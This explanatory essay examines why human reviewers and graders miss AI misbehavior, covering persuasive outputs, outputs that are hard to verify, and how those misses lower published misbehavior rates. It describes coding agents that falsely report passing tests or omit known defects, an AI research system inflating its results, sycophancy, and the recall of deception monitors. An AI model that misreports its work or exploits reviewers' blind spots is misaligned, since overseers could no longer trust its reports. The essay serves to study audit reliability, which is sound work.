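# Why human reviewers miss AI misbehavior when outputs are persuasive or hard to verify

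## What a reviewer false negative is and why audits depend on it

A reviewer false negative, or miss, happens when someone checking an AI system's output labels it acceptable although it contains the misbehavior or error they were looking for. The output is mostly text and code from large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents that edit files, run commands and report what they did. Companies that build these models publish estimates of how often the models misbehave, and these estimates can inform decisions to release a model. People assign some of the labels behind the estimates and check the software that assigns the rest, so misses tend to make a model look better behaved than it is.

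Misbehavior is conduct that the rules set for a model forbid. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three categories: violations of safety rules or permissions; sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the conversation leads the model to give a different answer than it otherwise would; and specification gaming, where the model satisfies the scoring of a task without doing what the task was for. An audit is an organized attempt to find misbehavior in a set of outputs or to estimate how common it is. The person who labels the outputs is called a reviewer, and a language model that does this is called a grader.

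Scoring a reviewer or a grader requires comparing their labels with reference labels, which the scorer treats as correct, whether or not they are. The counts below come from an invented audit of 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain misbehavior.

| | Reviewer labels it misbehavior | Reviewer labels it acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains misbehavior | 70 (caught) | 30 (misses) | 100 |
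| Output is acceptable | 9 (false alarms) | 891 (correctly passed) | 900 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The miss rate is the other 30%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer passes, here 891 of 900, or 99%, which leaves a false alarm rate of 1%. This audit would report a misbehavior rate of 7.9%, when the true rate is 10%. The reviewer labels 961 of the 1,000 outputs correctly but still misses almost a third of the misbehavior. When misbehavior is rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of misses.

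Some papers use "false positive" for what an auditor would call a false negative, or a miss. If a study scores approval of an answer, then approving a wrong answer is a false positive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way.

### From a sample of traffic to a published rate

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates rates of misbehavior from user traffic. They sample user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader with a fixed prompt labels each reply for a given category of misbehavior. They divide the number of flagged replies by the number sampled and express the rate per 100,000 replies. They say they have validated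 these measurement procedures but note that the procedures may be imperfect. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026), the safety document that accompanied its release, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy. That is about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, so changing a few dozen labels per 100,000 would change the rate considerably.

Human judgment can enter this path at two points, one of which is direct labeling. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and the record of commands, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported statement about the agent's own actions and results, in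 162 reports (37.24%). If these two readers missed all the unfaithful claims in a report, that report was left out of the 162, which lowered the percentage.

Reviewer errors can also affect how a classifier is scored. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI reported that an automated monitor had flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from its older model o3 and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. Because there was too much traffic for people to read, OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated 84% recall and 81% precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are deceptive). The card does not state who labeled that set. According to the system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI staff labeled 21 real internal transcripts as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the monitor caught them 97.6% of the time. On 63 transcripts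 that staff considered borderline, recall at the same threshold was 69%. These percentages measure agreement with the staff's labels. People at OpenAI also mainly review transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4, so a serious case with a lower rating may never reach a person who could correct it.

A wrong reference label distorts the measured accuracy of any detector scored against it, and this is easy to overlook. The coding-agent study by Yang and colleagues also used its human labels as the ground truth for an automated detector. If both annotators had missed an unfaithful claim, a detector that caught it would be marked as raising a false alarm, and a detector that missed it too would be marked as correct.

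Rechecks have found such labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested an automated evaluator of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. Reviewers relabeled all 84 responses on which the evaluator and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. Of the 74 responses that only the human had labeled as jailbreaks, 16 were acceptable, and of the 10 that only the evaluator had flagged, 2 were real jailbreaks. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests graders of answers drawn from source documents, human readers examined 25 apparent false alarms and found that none was genuine. In 22 of them, the grader had caught a real error that the reference label did not cover. The jailbreak recheck covered only disagreements, so it could not have found a bad response that both the evaluator and the first labeler had passed.

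### A working test for a miss

The definition of a miss depends on what an output really contains, which is often disputed. A more usable test is whether the same reviewer would change the label from "acceptable" to "misbehavior" if given full evidence and unlimited time, including time to learn whatever they did not know. If so, the original label was a miss. The test keeps the same reviewer so that their standard stays fixed and only the facts can change the label.

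*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on a small scale. Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it. Annotators still accepted 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, about 89%, and several of the 500 pairs kept more than one label that an annotator still defended. In the second round, annotators saw one another's explanations but no new evidence, so this is a weaker test than the one proposed here.

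Reviewers' labels can still conflict after a second look, in which case the reviewers disagree about definitions. For example, the GPT-5 system card reports that gpt-5-thinking measured as more deceptive than o3 in one category, where it decided not to cite sources although its instructions required citations. OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there were no relevant citations to give. Two reviewers who both know this can still disagree about whether the behavior is deception. A clearer rule might help them agree, but more review time will not.

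Some cases are also impossible to decide. Yang and colleagues sorted 395 claims that coding agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and left 56 unresolved because the surviving records did not show the state of the work at the time. Auditors need to count such cases separately, because classing them as "acceptable" lowers the measured rate even if no reviewer has made a mistake.

The test can miss some wrong labels. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about the safety of a future model. A reviewer might keep a wrong label on such a task indefinitely, and the test would not count it as an error.

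### Three examples

Suppose a coding agent skips two tests and then reports that all tests pass. A reviewer who reads only the final message accepts the report. If the same reviewer changes the label after seeing the skipped tests in the command log, the original label was a false negative. If the reviewer keeps the label because their rule allows "all tests pass" when some were skipped, the dispute is about the rule. Some audits don't rely on the reviewer's impression in such cases. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses simple counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare an agent's final message with its command log and find runs in which the agent claimed that tests pass without having run any.

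Now suppose that the report leaves out a failed run. Every sentence in it may still be true, so the reviewer has no false statement to find. The failure would appear in the log, but whether the label should change depends on what the agent knew and whether the failure mattered to the reader. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, makes this distinction in one of its coding tasks. The agent recorded in its working notes that the required change was missing, but in its final report it said only that all tests were passing. The benchmark faults the agent for omitting the known defect, but not for omitting a later failure on hidden tests, which only the evaluator could see.

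Omissions may be hard for automated reviewers as well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers and found that every AI reviewing system struggled with errors of omission. Seven errors escaped all the systems, including the removal of one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures. This evidence is about software reading papers, so it applies only by analogy to people reading agents' reports.

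The third example is an honest mistake. A model gives the wrong year for a treaty, and gives the same year whenever anyone asks. The reviewer accepts the answer, but would mark it wrong after checking a reference book, so in a check for errors this is a miss. In an audit for deception, the label "acceptable" would stand under the definition in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, because the answer doesn't misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions.

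### Error and misbehavior

An error is a fault in an output's content, and misbehavior is a breach of the rules for conduct. Either can occur without the other. Yang and colleagues point out in the coding-agent study that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or give a false account of work that succeeded.

Telling misbehavior from honest mistakes takes extra measurement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples. MASK first elicits a model's answer without pressure, treats that answer as the model's belief, and then tests whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. A false statement that matches the belief is a mistake. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues use a similar method for sycophancy, keeping only cases where a model first answered correctly and then switched to a wrong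 answer after the prompt hinted at it. They acknowledge that outside controlled conditions it is often hard to tell gaming from incompetence.

Researchers nevertheless use studies of wrong answers as evidence about missed misbehavior, mostly because reference labels are easier to get. An answer key or a set of unit tests can show whether an answer is wrong, whereas labeling deception requires knowing what the model did or had concluded. The reviewer's task is also similar in both settings, since it involves reading something plausible and deciding whether to accept it. But it would be a mistake to apply the numbers from studies of wrong answers to missed misbehavior.

 

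Studies of wrong answers are decent evidence that people accept convincing falsehoods, but poor evidence of how much deception an audit misses. Misbehavior often leaves traces in logs or in the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), so a reviewer who has those traces may catch what someone reading only the answers could not. On the other hand, concealment could make misbehavior harder to spot than an innocent mistake. Accuracy and honesty also need not improve together as models change. Across 27 models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training, while honesty tended to fall (a rank correlation of about −0.6 with computing power).

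### Persuasive and hard to verify

An output is persuasive if its wording, confidence or argument makes reviewers more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. It is hard to verify if the reviewer lacks the evidence, skill or time to determine whether it is correct. This difficulty depends partly on the reviewer, so a report that is easy to verify for someone with the command log can be hard for someone without it.

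| | Reviewer can check it | Reviewer cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Not persuasive | A bare "done" above a program that crashes when run | A single unexplained figure from a database the reviewer cannot open |
| Persuasive | A confident, polished summary that contradicts the attached two-page document | A fluent account of a bug fix whose defect none of the available tests reveals |

Real cases often sit in the bottom right cell, which makes it difficult to tell whether persuasiveness or difficulty of verification caused a miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating the two. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a plausible defect. In some tasks the defect made a check fail visibly, and in others it gave no sign. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often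 missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. The study deliberately varied the available evidence, so the result is mainly about verification.

### The argument in four premises

The case that published misbehavior rates are too low, and increasingly so, rests on these premises:

1. Reviewers miss errors in persuasive outputs.
2. Reviewers miss errors that they cannot check.
3. Such errors make up a growing share of all errors as models improve.
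4. Published misbehavior rates rest on reviewers' labels, either directly or through graders that developers score against those labels.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give a reason to expect reviewers to miss a growing share of errors. They consider safety research written by AI agents and assume no hidden hostile aim in those agents. They argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument rests on training incentives and has yet to be confirmed by measurement. The share of missed errors could also grow while the total number of errors falls.

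One premise can be false while the others hold. If reviewers miss persuasive or uncheckable errors and published error rates depend on their labels, those rates will be too low unless false alarms offset the missed errors. The gap between published and true rates widens only if such errors become a larger share of the total. If that share doesn't grow, published rates might be too low by a fairly steady factor, and comparing a model with its successor could still be sound. The rates depend least on reviewers' labels where a script can compare an agent's claims with its log.

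## Why people accept confident, well-argued wrong answers

The first premise is that reviewers miss errors in persuasive outputs. A good test compares how often people accept wrong answers with and without a feature that makes them more convincing. A high miss rate alone isn't enough evidence, because people get many hard questions wrong even when no one is persuading them. Researchers have studied several of these persuasive features, or cues: an assertive tone, a supporting explanation, citations, fluent and thorough writing, and agreement with what the reader already thinks.

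### Assertive tone

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable with human speakers, who tend to hedge when they are unsure. It works less well with a language model, because a one-line instruction can make the model sound more certain without giving it any new information.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured this effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had several models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers then marked whether each of 1,500 outputs contained particular kinds of error. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors the outputs really contained, the three researchers estimated the true rate by labeling 300 examples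 for each kind of error themselves.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive outputs and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written in the models' normal tone, apparently because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers, however, thought the cautious outputs contained more errors than the normal ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on crowdworkers' estimates.

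Crowdworkers also missed more inconsistencies, where the output misrepresents information in the request, when the output was assertive. They had the request in front of them, so tone seems to cause misses even when reviewers could check the error. However, the researchers knew their hypothesis when they labeled, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

A general good impression may work in the same way. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included outputs that a model had written for a different request. They told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked these outputs as containing more factual errors. The researchers suspect that people first decide whether a response is good and then find errors to match. If they are right, people would also find fewer errors in a polished response. Assertiveness and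 overall quality ratings were correlated (0.68), although it is unclear which one drives the other.

### A supporting explanation

An explanation gives the reader something to evaluate besides the answer. The reader can easily see whether the reasons are coherent, but finding out whether they are true takes much longer. A reader who checks only for coherence will accept a wrong answer that has a coherent explanation.

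In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use facts from Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool each other. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, and 16 people saw each type of evidence. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, said whether the claim was true and explained why. It was right 78% of the time. The table shows the share of claims people judged correctly.

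| What people saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The claim and ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The claim, the passages and an explanation with citations | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation sided with it 65% of the time, while people who saw only the claim made the same mistake 51% of the time. The explanation therefore accounts for about 14 percentage points of the errors, and the difficulty of the claims accounts for most of the rest. The 65% figure is based on only about 70 judgments, because 16 readers each judged 20 claims and ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of them.

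Explanations still helped on average, raising accuracy across all claims from 59% to 74%. A reader who copied ChatGPT's verdict every time would have scored 78%, better than readers who made up their own minds. Deferring makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but an auditor who always defers catches no bad outputs.

Readers who rejected a wrong explanation usually had an easy way to do it. About 41% of these correct rejections relied on a contradiction within the explanation. In one case, ChatGPT was given the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then gave the same two places in its explanation. The model behind ChatGPT here, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old, and readers may find fewer such contradictions in a newer model's explanations.

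Readers also showed little sign of knowing when to be careful, spending about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. Across the groups given some evidence to read, average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An audit that rechecks only the labels reviewers feel unsure about would probably miss many of these mistakes.

### Citations

A citation implies that a source supports the claim, so readers may trust the answer more without opening the source. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users of generative AI took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

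The experiment by Si and colleagues is only a partial test of citations, because the group that saw an explanation with citations also saw the full passages they pointed to. When ChatGPT was wrong, this group judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw only the passages judged 54% correctly. This suggests that the explanation drew some readers away from the evidence in front of them, even though they spent almost three minutes on each claim.

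Citations can help a reviewer catch an error because they show where to look. In the group that saw both explanations and passages, about 64% of the correct rejections relied on the passages. But people who trusted a wrong explanation often said that its quotations had convinced them, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. I expect the effect depends on whether reviewers open the sources.

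### Fluency and length

People usually need effort and knowledge to write something thorough and well organized, so readers may take such writing as evidence of both. A language model can write this way even when it is wrong. Longer answers also give readers more to check.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then asked 12 people with programming experience to rate pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, for correctness and quality. Participants had 20 minutes and covered about five questions each. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

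Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. In interviews afterward, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, easy-to-read solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of those answers were incorrect. On average, however, they rated the human answers higher for correctness, giving them 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's answers 3.21.

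In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used more words associated with confidence and analytical thinking, while human answers warned of side effects more often. Participants may have been responding to these differences. But nobody in the study read the same wrong answers in plainer prose, so we don't know how much of the 39% miss rate for these fluent answers was due to their fluency. The main evidence that fluency mattered comes from the interviews, and people are sometimes wrong about why they believed something.

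### Agreement with the reader's view

People have less reason to check a statement they already believe, so they may accept a model's wrong answer because it agrees with them. This is one reason researchers worry about sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each of 23 features of a response, such as whether it was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, affected whether people preferred it. They had GPT-4 identify these features in 15,000 pairs of responses from data that Anthropic had collected to train its models, which recorded the response a person preferred in each pair. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage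 points.

A later analysis seems to weaken the evidence that people prefer agreement for its own sake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences, including Anthropic's, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for responses that correctly agree.

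Sharma and colleagues also ran a direct test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception, one response agreed with it convincingly, and another corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. The researchers had made the false responses unusually strong by generating 4,096 candidates for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) scored highest.

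The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the test mostly measures whether outsiders can recognize a persuasive falsehood. This makes it a fairly good model of an audit, in which a reviewer typically reads someone else's conversation, but less informative about flattery. The researchers expected independent readers to be more reliable than the users themselves.

The evidence on people who do hold the view in question is mostly about trust. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which participants rated agreeable responses as higher in quality, trusted the agreeable models more and thought them less biased. These ratings don't directly show that participants accepted a particular false statement. In an audit, agreement might matter most when an output confirms what the reviewer expects, for example when an agent reports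 success on a task that looked easy.

### Wrong answers that people could have checked

Many of the wrong answers in these experiments were also hard to check, which may explain some of the misses. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead used problems that most adults can check with simple reasoning. They adapted these from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

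Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Some people worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or what Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as a wrong answer that sounded confident. Osmani reports in *Cognitive Surrender*, a commentary on the research, that participants accepted the wrong answer on 73% of the trials where the chatbot erred. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender." Participants' confidence also rose when they had access to the chatbot, even though half of its answers were deliberately wrong.

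The 73% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some participants would have got these questions wrong without it. Still, the study is good evidence that people accept wrong answers they can check. According to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, participants who scored higher on fluid intelligence were more likely to overrule the chatbot when it was wrong, and those who saw AI as authoritative were more likely to follow it.

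Participants could go to the chatbot for help with a problem they had to solve, whereas an auditor receives a finished output and has to judge it. In comments to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said that showing people a ready-made AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. His concern was that ready-made answers are a poor way to study surrender, but the same difference makes it uncertain how far his results apply to auditors, who might be more skeptical of an answer they didn't ask for.

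### Changing an opinion and accepting a falsehood

Research on AI persuasion often measures whether people change their opinions, rather than whether they accept wrong answers. Opinions on policy can't be graded as correct or incorrect, so someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument may not have made a mistake.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary crowdworkers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and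 competed for cash prizes.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. In a second experiment, the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

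Participants were barely more likely to think their persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. This suggests that people don't notice false claims just by reading them in a persuasive conversation.

But these results don't measure how often reviewers miss errors. The participants were not looking for errors, the AI had instructions to persuade them, and they talked with it for a median of 14 minutes. A reviewer reads a transcript with a specific fault in mind, and most of the outputs in an audit come from models that were not told to persuade anyone. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this would help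 little in an audit because reviewers usually label an output soon after reading it.

Experiments on conspiracy theories are closer to the reviewer's problem because these theories make claims that are true or false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were uncertain about with a language model. The model was told to argue for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It could substantially raise or lower average belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, although arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more than those who heard the case against it.

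This is evidence that a model can argue people into believing something false. But the participants started out uncertain and had only the conversation to rely on, and they reported how strongly they believed the theory rather than deciding whether to approve an output.

### Would trained auditors do better?

These results may not fully apply to auditors, because most of these participants were ordinary people doing a short online task. An auditor is looking for faults, may know the subject well and has a professional reason to get the label right. These differences should reduce misses, but it is unclear by how much.

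Asking people to check for errors doesn't seem to ensure that they find them. The crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment had to say whether each output contained a factual error, and the programmers who assessed ChatGPT's answers had to rate their correctness, but both groups missed many errors. Greater care does appear to help, since Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors in the outputs than their crowdworkers did. They suggest that trained and incentivized annotators might reduce the problem, but did not test this.

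The evidence on whether expertise helps is less clear. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking wrong answers, although six of the 12 participants blamed their own lack of expertise. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies in which experts relied too much on AI, especially on tasks slightly outside their specialty, such as programming in an unfamiliar language. They also describe experienced developers who assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. They argue that current AI agents undermine human oversight, so their paper is not a neutral survey of the evidence.

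None of these experiments tested physicians, lawyers or professional auditors reviewing AI outputs in their own field. Results from such people would be a better guide to audits than those from crowdworkers. The miss rates above are therefore weak estimates of how often a trained auditor would fail, even if the cues affect auditors in the same direction.

General warnings probably don't help much. Kabir and colleagues note that ChatGPT's interface already displayed a warning about inaccurate information, but they consider such a broad warning insufficient. Participants in their study correctly identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time, so most had some reason to be suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Specific information may work better. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and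 colleagues, a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, but an auditor would need to know about an error before anyone could correct it.

Auditors might also do worse than the participants in these experiments, because misbehavior can be far rarer in deployment than wrong answers were in the studies. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's research, as were 22% of ChatGPT's verdicts in the fact-checking experiment. A reviewer who has just read several hundred acceptable outputs has good reason to expect the next one to be acceptable too, and may read it less carefully.

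## When reviewers lack the evidence or time to check an answer

The second premise is that reviewers miss errors they cannot check, even when nothing about them is persuasive. Suppose an agent totals a gym's accounts but ignores refunds, so it wrongly reports, "Members owe $4,210." A reviewer might still approve this plain sentence for any of four reasons.

| Why the error survives | In the gym example | What would reveal it |
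|---|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't see the evidence | The reviewer has the total but not the transactions | Access to the transactions |
| The reviewer's tests don't reach the fault | The reviewer reruns the program on accounts with no refunds | A test that includes a refund |
| Checking takes longer than the reviewer has | There are 3,000 transactions and the reviewer has ten minutes | More time |
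| The reviewer lacks the skill | The reviewer can't read the program that produced the total | Learning to read it |

Each of these is a miss under the working test given earlier. The reasons often overlap. For example, someone who can't read the program will also struggle to design a good test of it.

### Evidence the reviewer doesn't see

Research papers written by AI systems are a good example, because their readers did not watch the experiments. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. In one test they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the data without telling the systems, so a sound method could score only about 80% or 70%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had often used only part of the data or generated its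 own, and its papers sometimes omitted this. Even skilled readers can't discover such a substitution if the paper doesn't mention it.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the missing records would help an auditor. For each of four faults, such as letting test data leak into training or reporting only the best of many results, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. They planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs. With only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, which is close to guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Overall accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%.

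The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers scored it against labels assigned by hand. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites what appears to be the same study but refers only to "the auditor," which a reader could take to mean a person. It gives an accuracy of 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with workflow records, figures that may come from a later version of the study. Neither pair of figures measures the accuracy of human reviewers. Missing records would handicap people too, although an experienced scientist might infer more from a paper than Gemini did.

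Reviewers who have the records can still miss an error if the relevant part is hard to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which a research report gave the rate at which a classifier confused two rare classes as 34%, when it was actually 43%. Only five of nine AI auditors noticed. The correct figure was in the output of a computational notebook but not in the main results table.

### Tests that don't reach the fault

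The most detailed evidence on people comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers and silent defects, discussed earlier. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much checking. Some had done so deliberately, because the stakes were low or the AI had been doing well. Others realized only afterward that they had stopped paying attention, and one described being "snapped" out of it when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several judged an agent's work mainly by whether the result ran, and could spend a long time prompting and approving without considering whether the work was right.

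The researchers therefore designed an experiment in which code could run and still be wrong. The 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks that participants had to run before submitting. In the remaining two, the defect made those checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

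Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The researchers used messages, test code and activity logs to reconstruct how each attempt ended.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
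| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The first four rows are misses as defined here, so participants missed the defect in 39 of 71 cases, or 55%. In 34 of those 39, the participant never produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Most people did check, but their checks would have given the same result whether or not the defect was there.

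How often people caught a defect depended heavily on the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds, as in the gym example. A member with a charge and an equal refund should owe nothing, so a test with those two entries would expose the fault. Nine of 12 participants fixed it. In another task, the code merged gym classes that ran back to back. Only a test in which one class ended exactly when the next began would expose this fault, and one of 12 participants fixed it. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.5 and 4.1 out of 5. An auditor who measures reviewers' sensitivity with one set of planted errors could therefore get a very different result with another set.

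Confidence was also a poor guide to individual mistakes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they didn't. The difference also appeared in comparisons of the same participant's two silent-defect tasks.

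One participant said the solution seemed correct because the tests and the required checks had passed. A passing check may have given people a reason to stop looking, despite the warning about its limits. But every participant had these checks, so we can't tell how much they reassured people compared with having no checks.

Participants learned the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did some extra checking on about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but more of the checks in the second round addressed a relevant requirement. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed after they learned that they had submitted faulty code, averaging 4.2 in the first round and 4.1 in the second.

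Seeing a failure may also have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it would support the earlier concern that reviewers read less carefully after a run of acceptable outputs.

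Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, who worked on short exercises that at least one of them considered low stakes. But four of the six tasks contained a defect, a much higher share than an auditor would usually see. The researchers also chose the silent defects to pass the checks, so the 55% miss rate applies to that kind of error and is weak evidence of how often people miss errors in general.

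### Checking that takes too long

Participants in the same experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code. The researchers describe no deadline for individual tasks, so the shorter times suggest that people stopped when they felt finished. Real deadlines would make this worse if reviewers behave like the interviewees, who said that under time pressure they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI reached its answer.

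Careful checking can be slow. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,019 recorded runs in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers, some for up to 100 steps. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in each run, then decided whether the agent had completed the task. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together. The labeling, including a second check of the hardest cases, took roughly 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final set.

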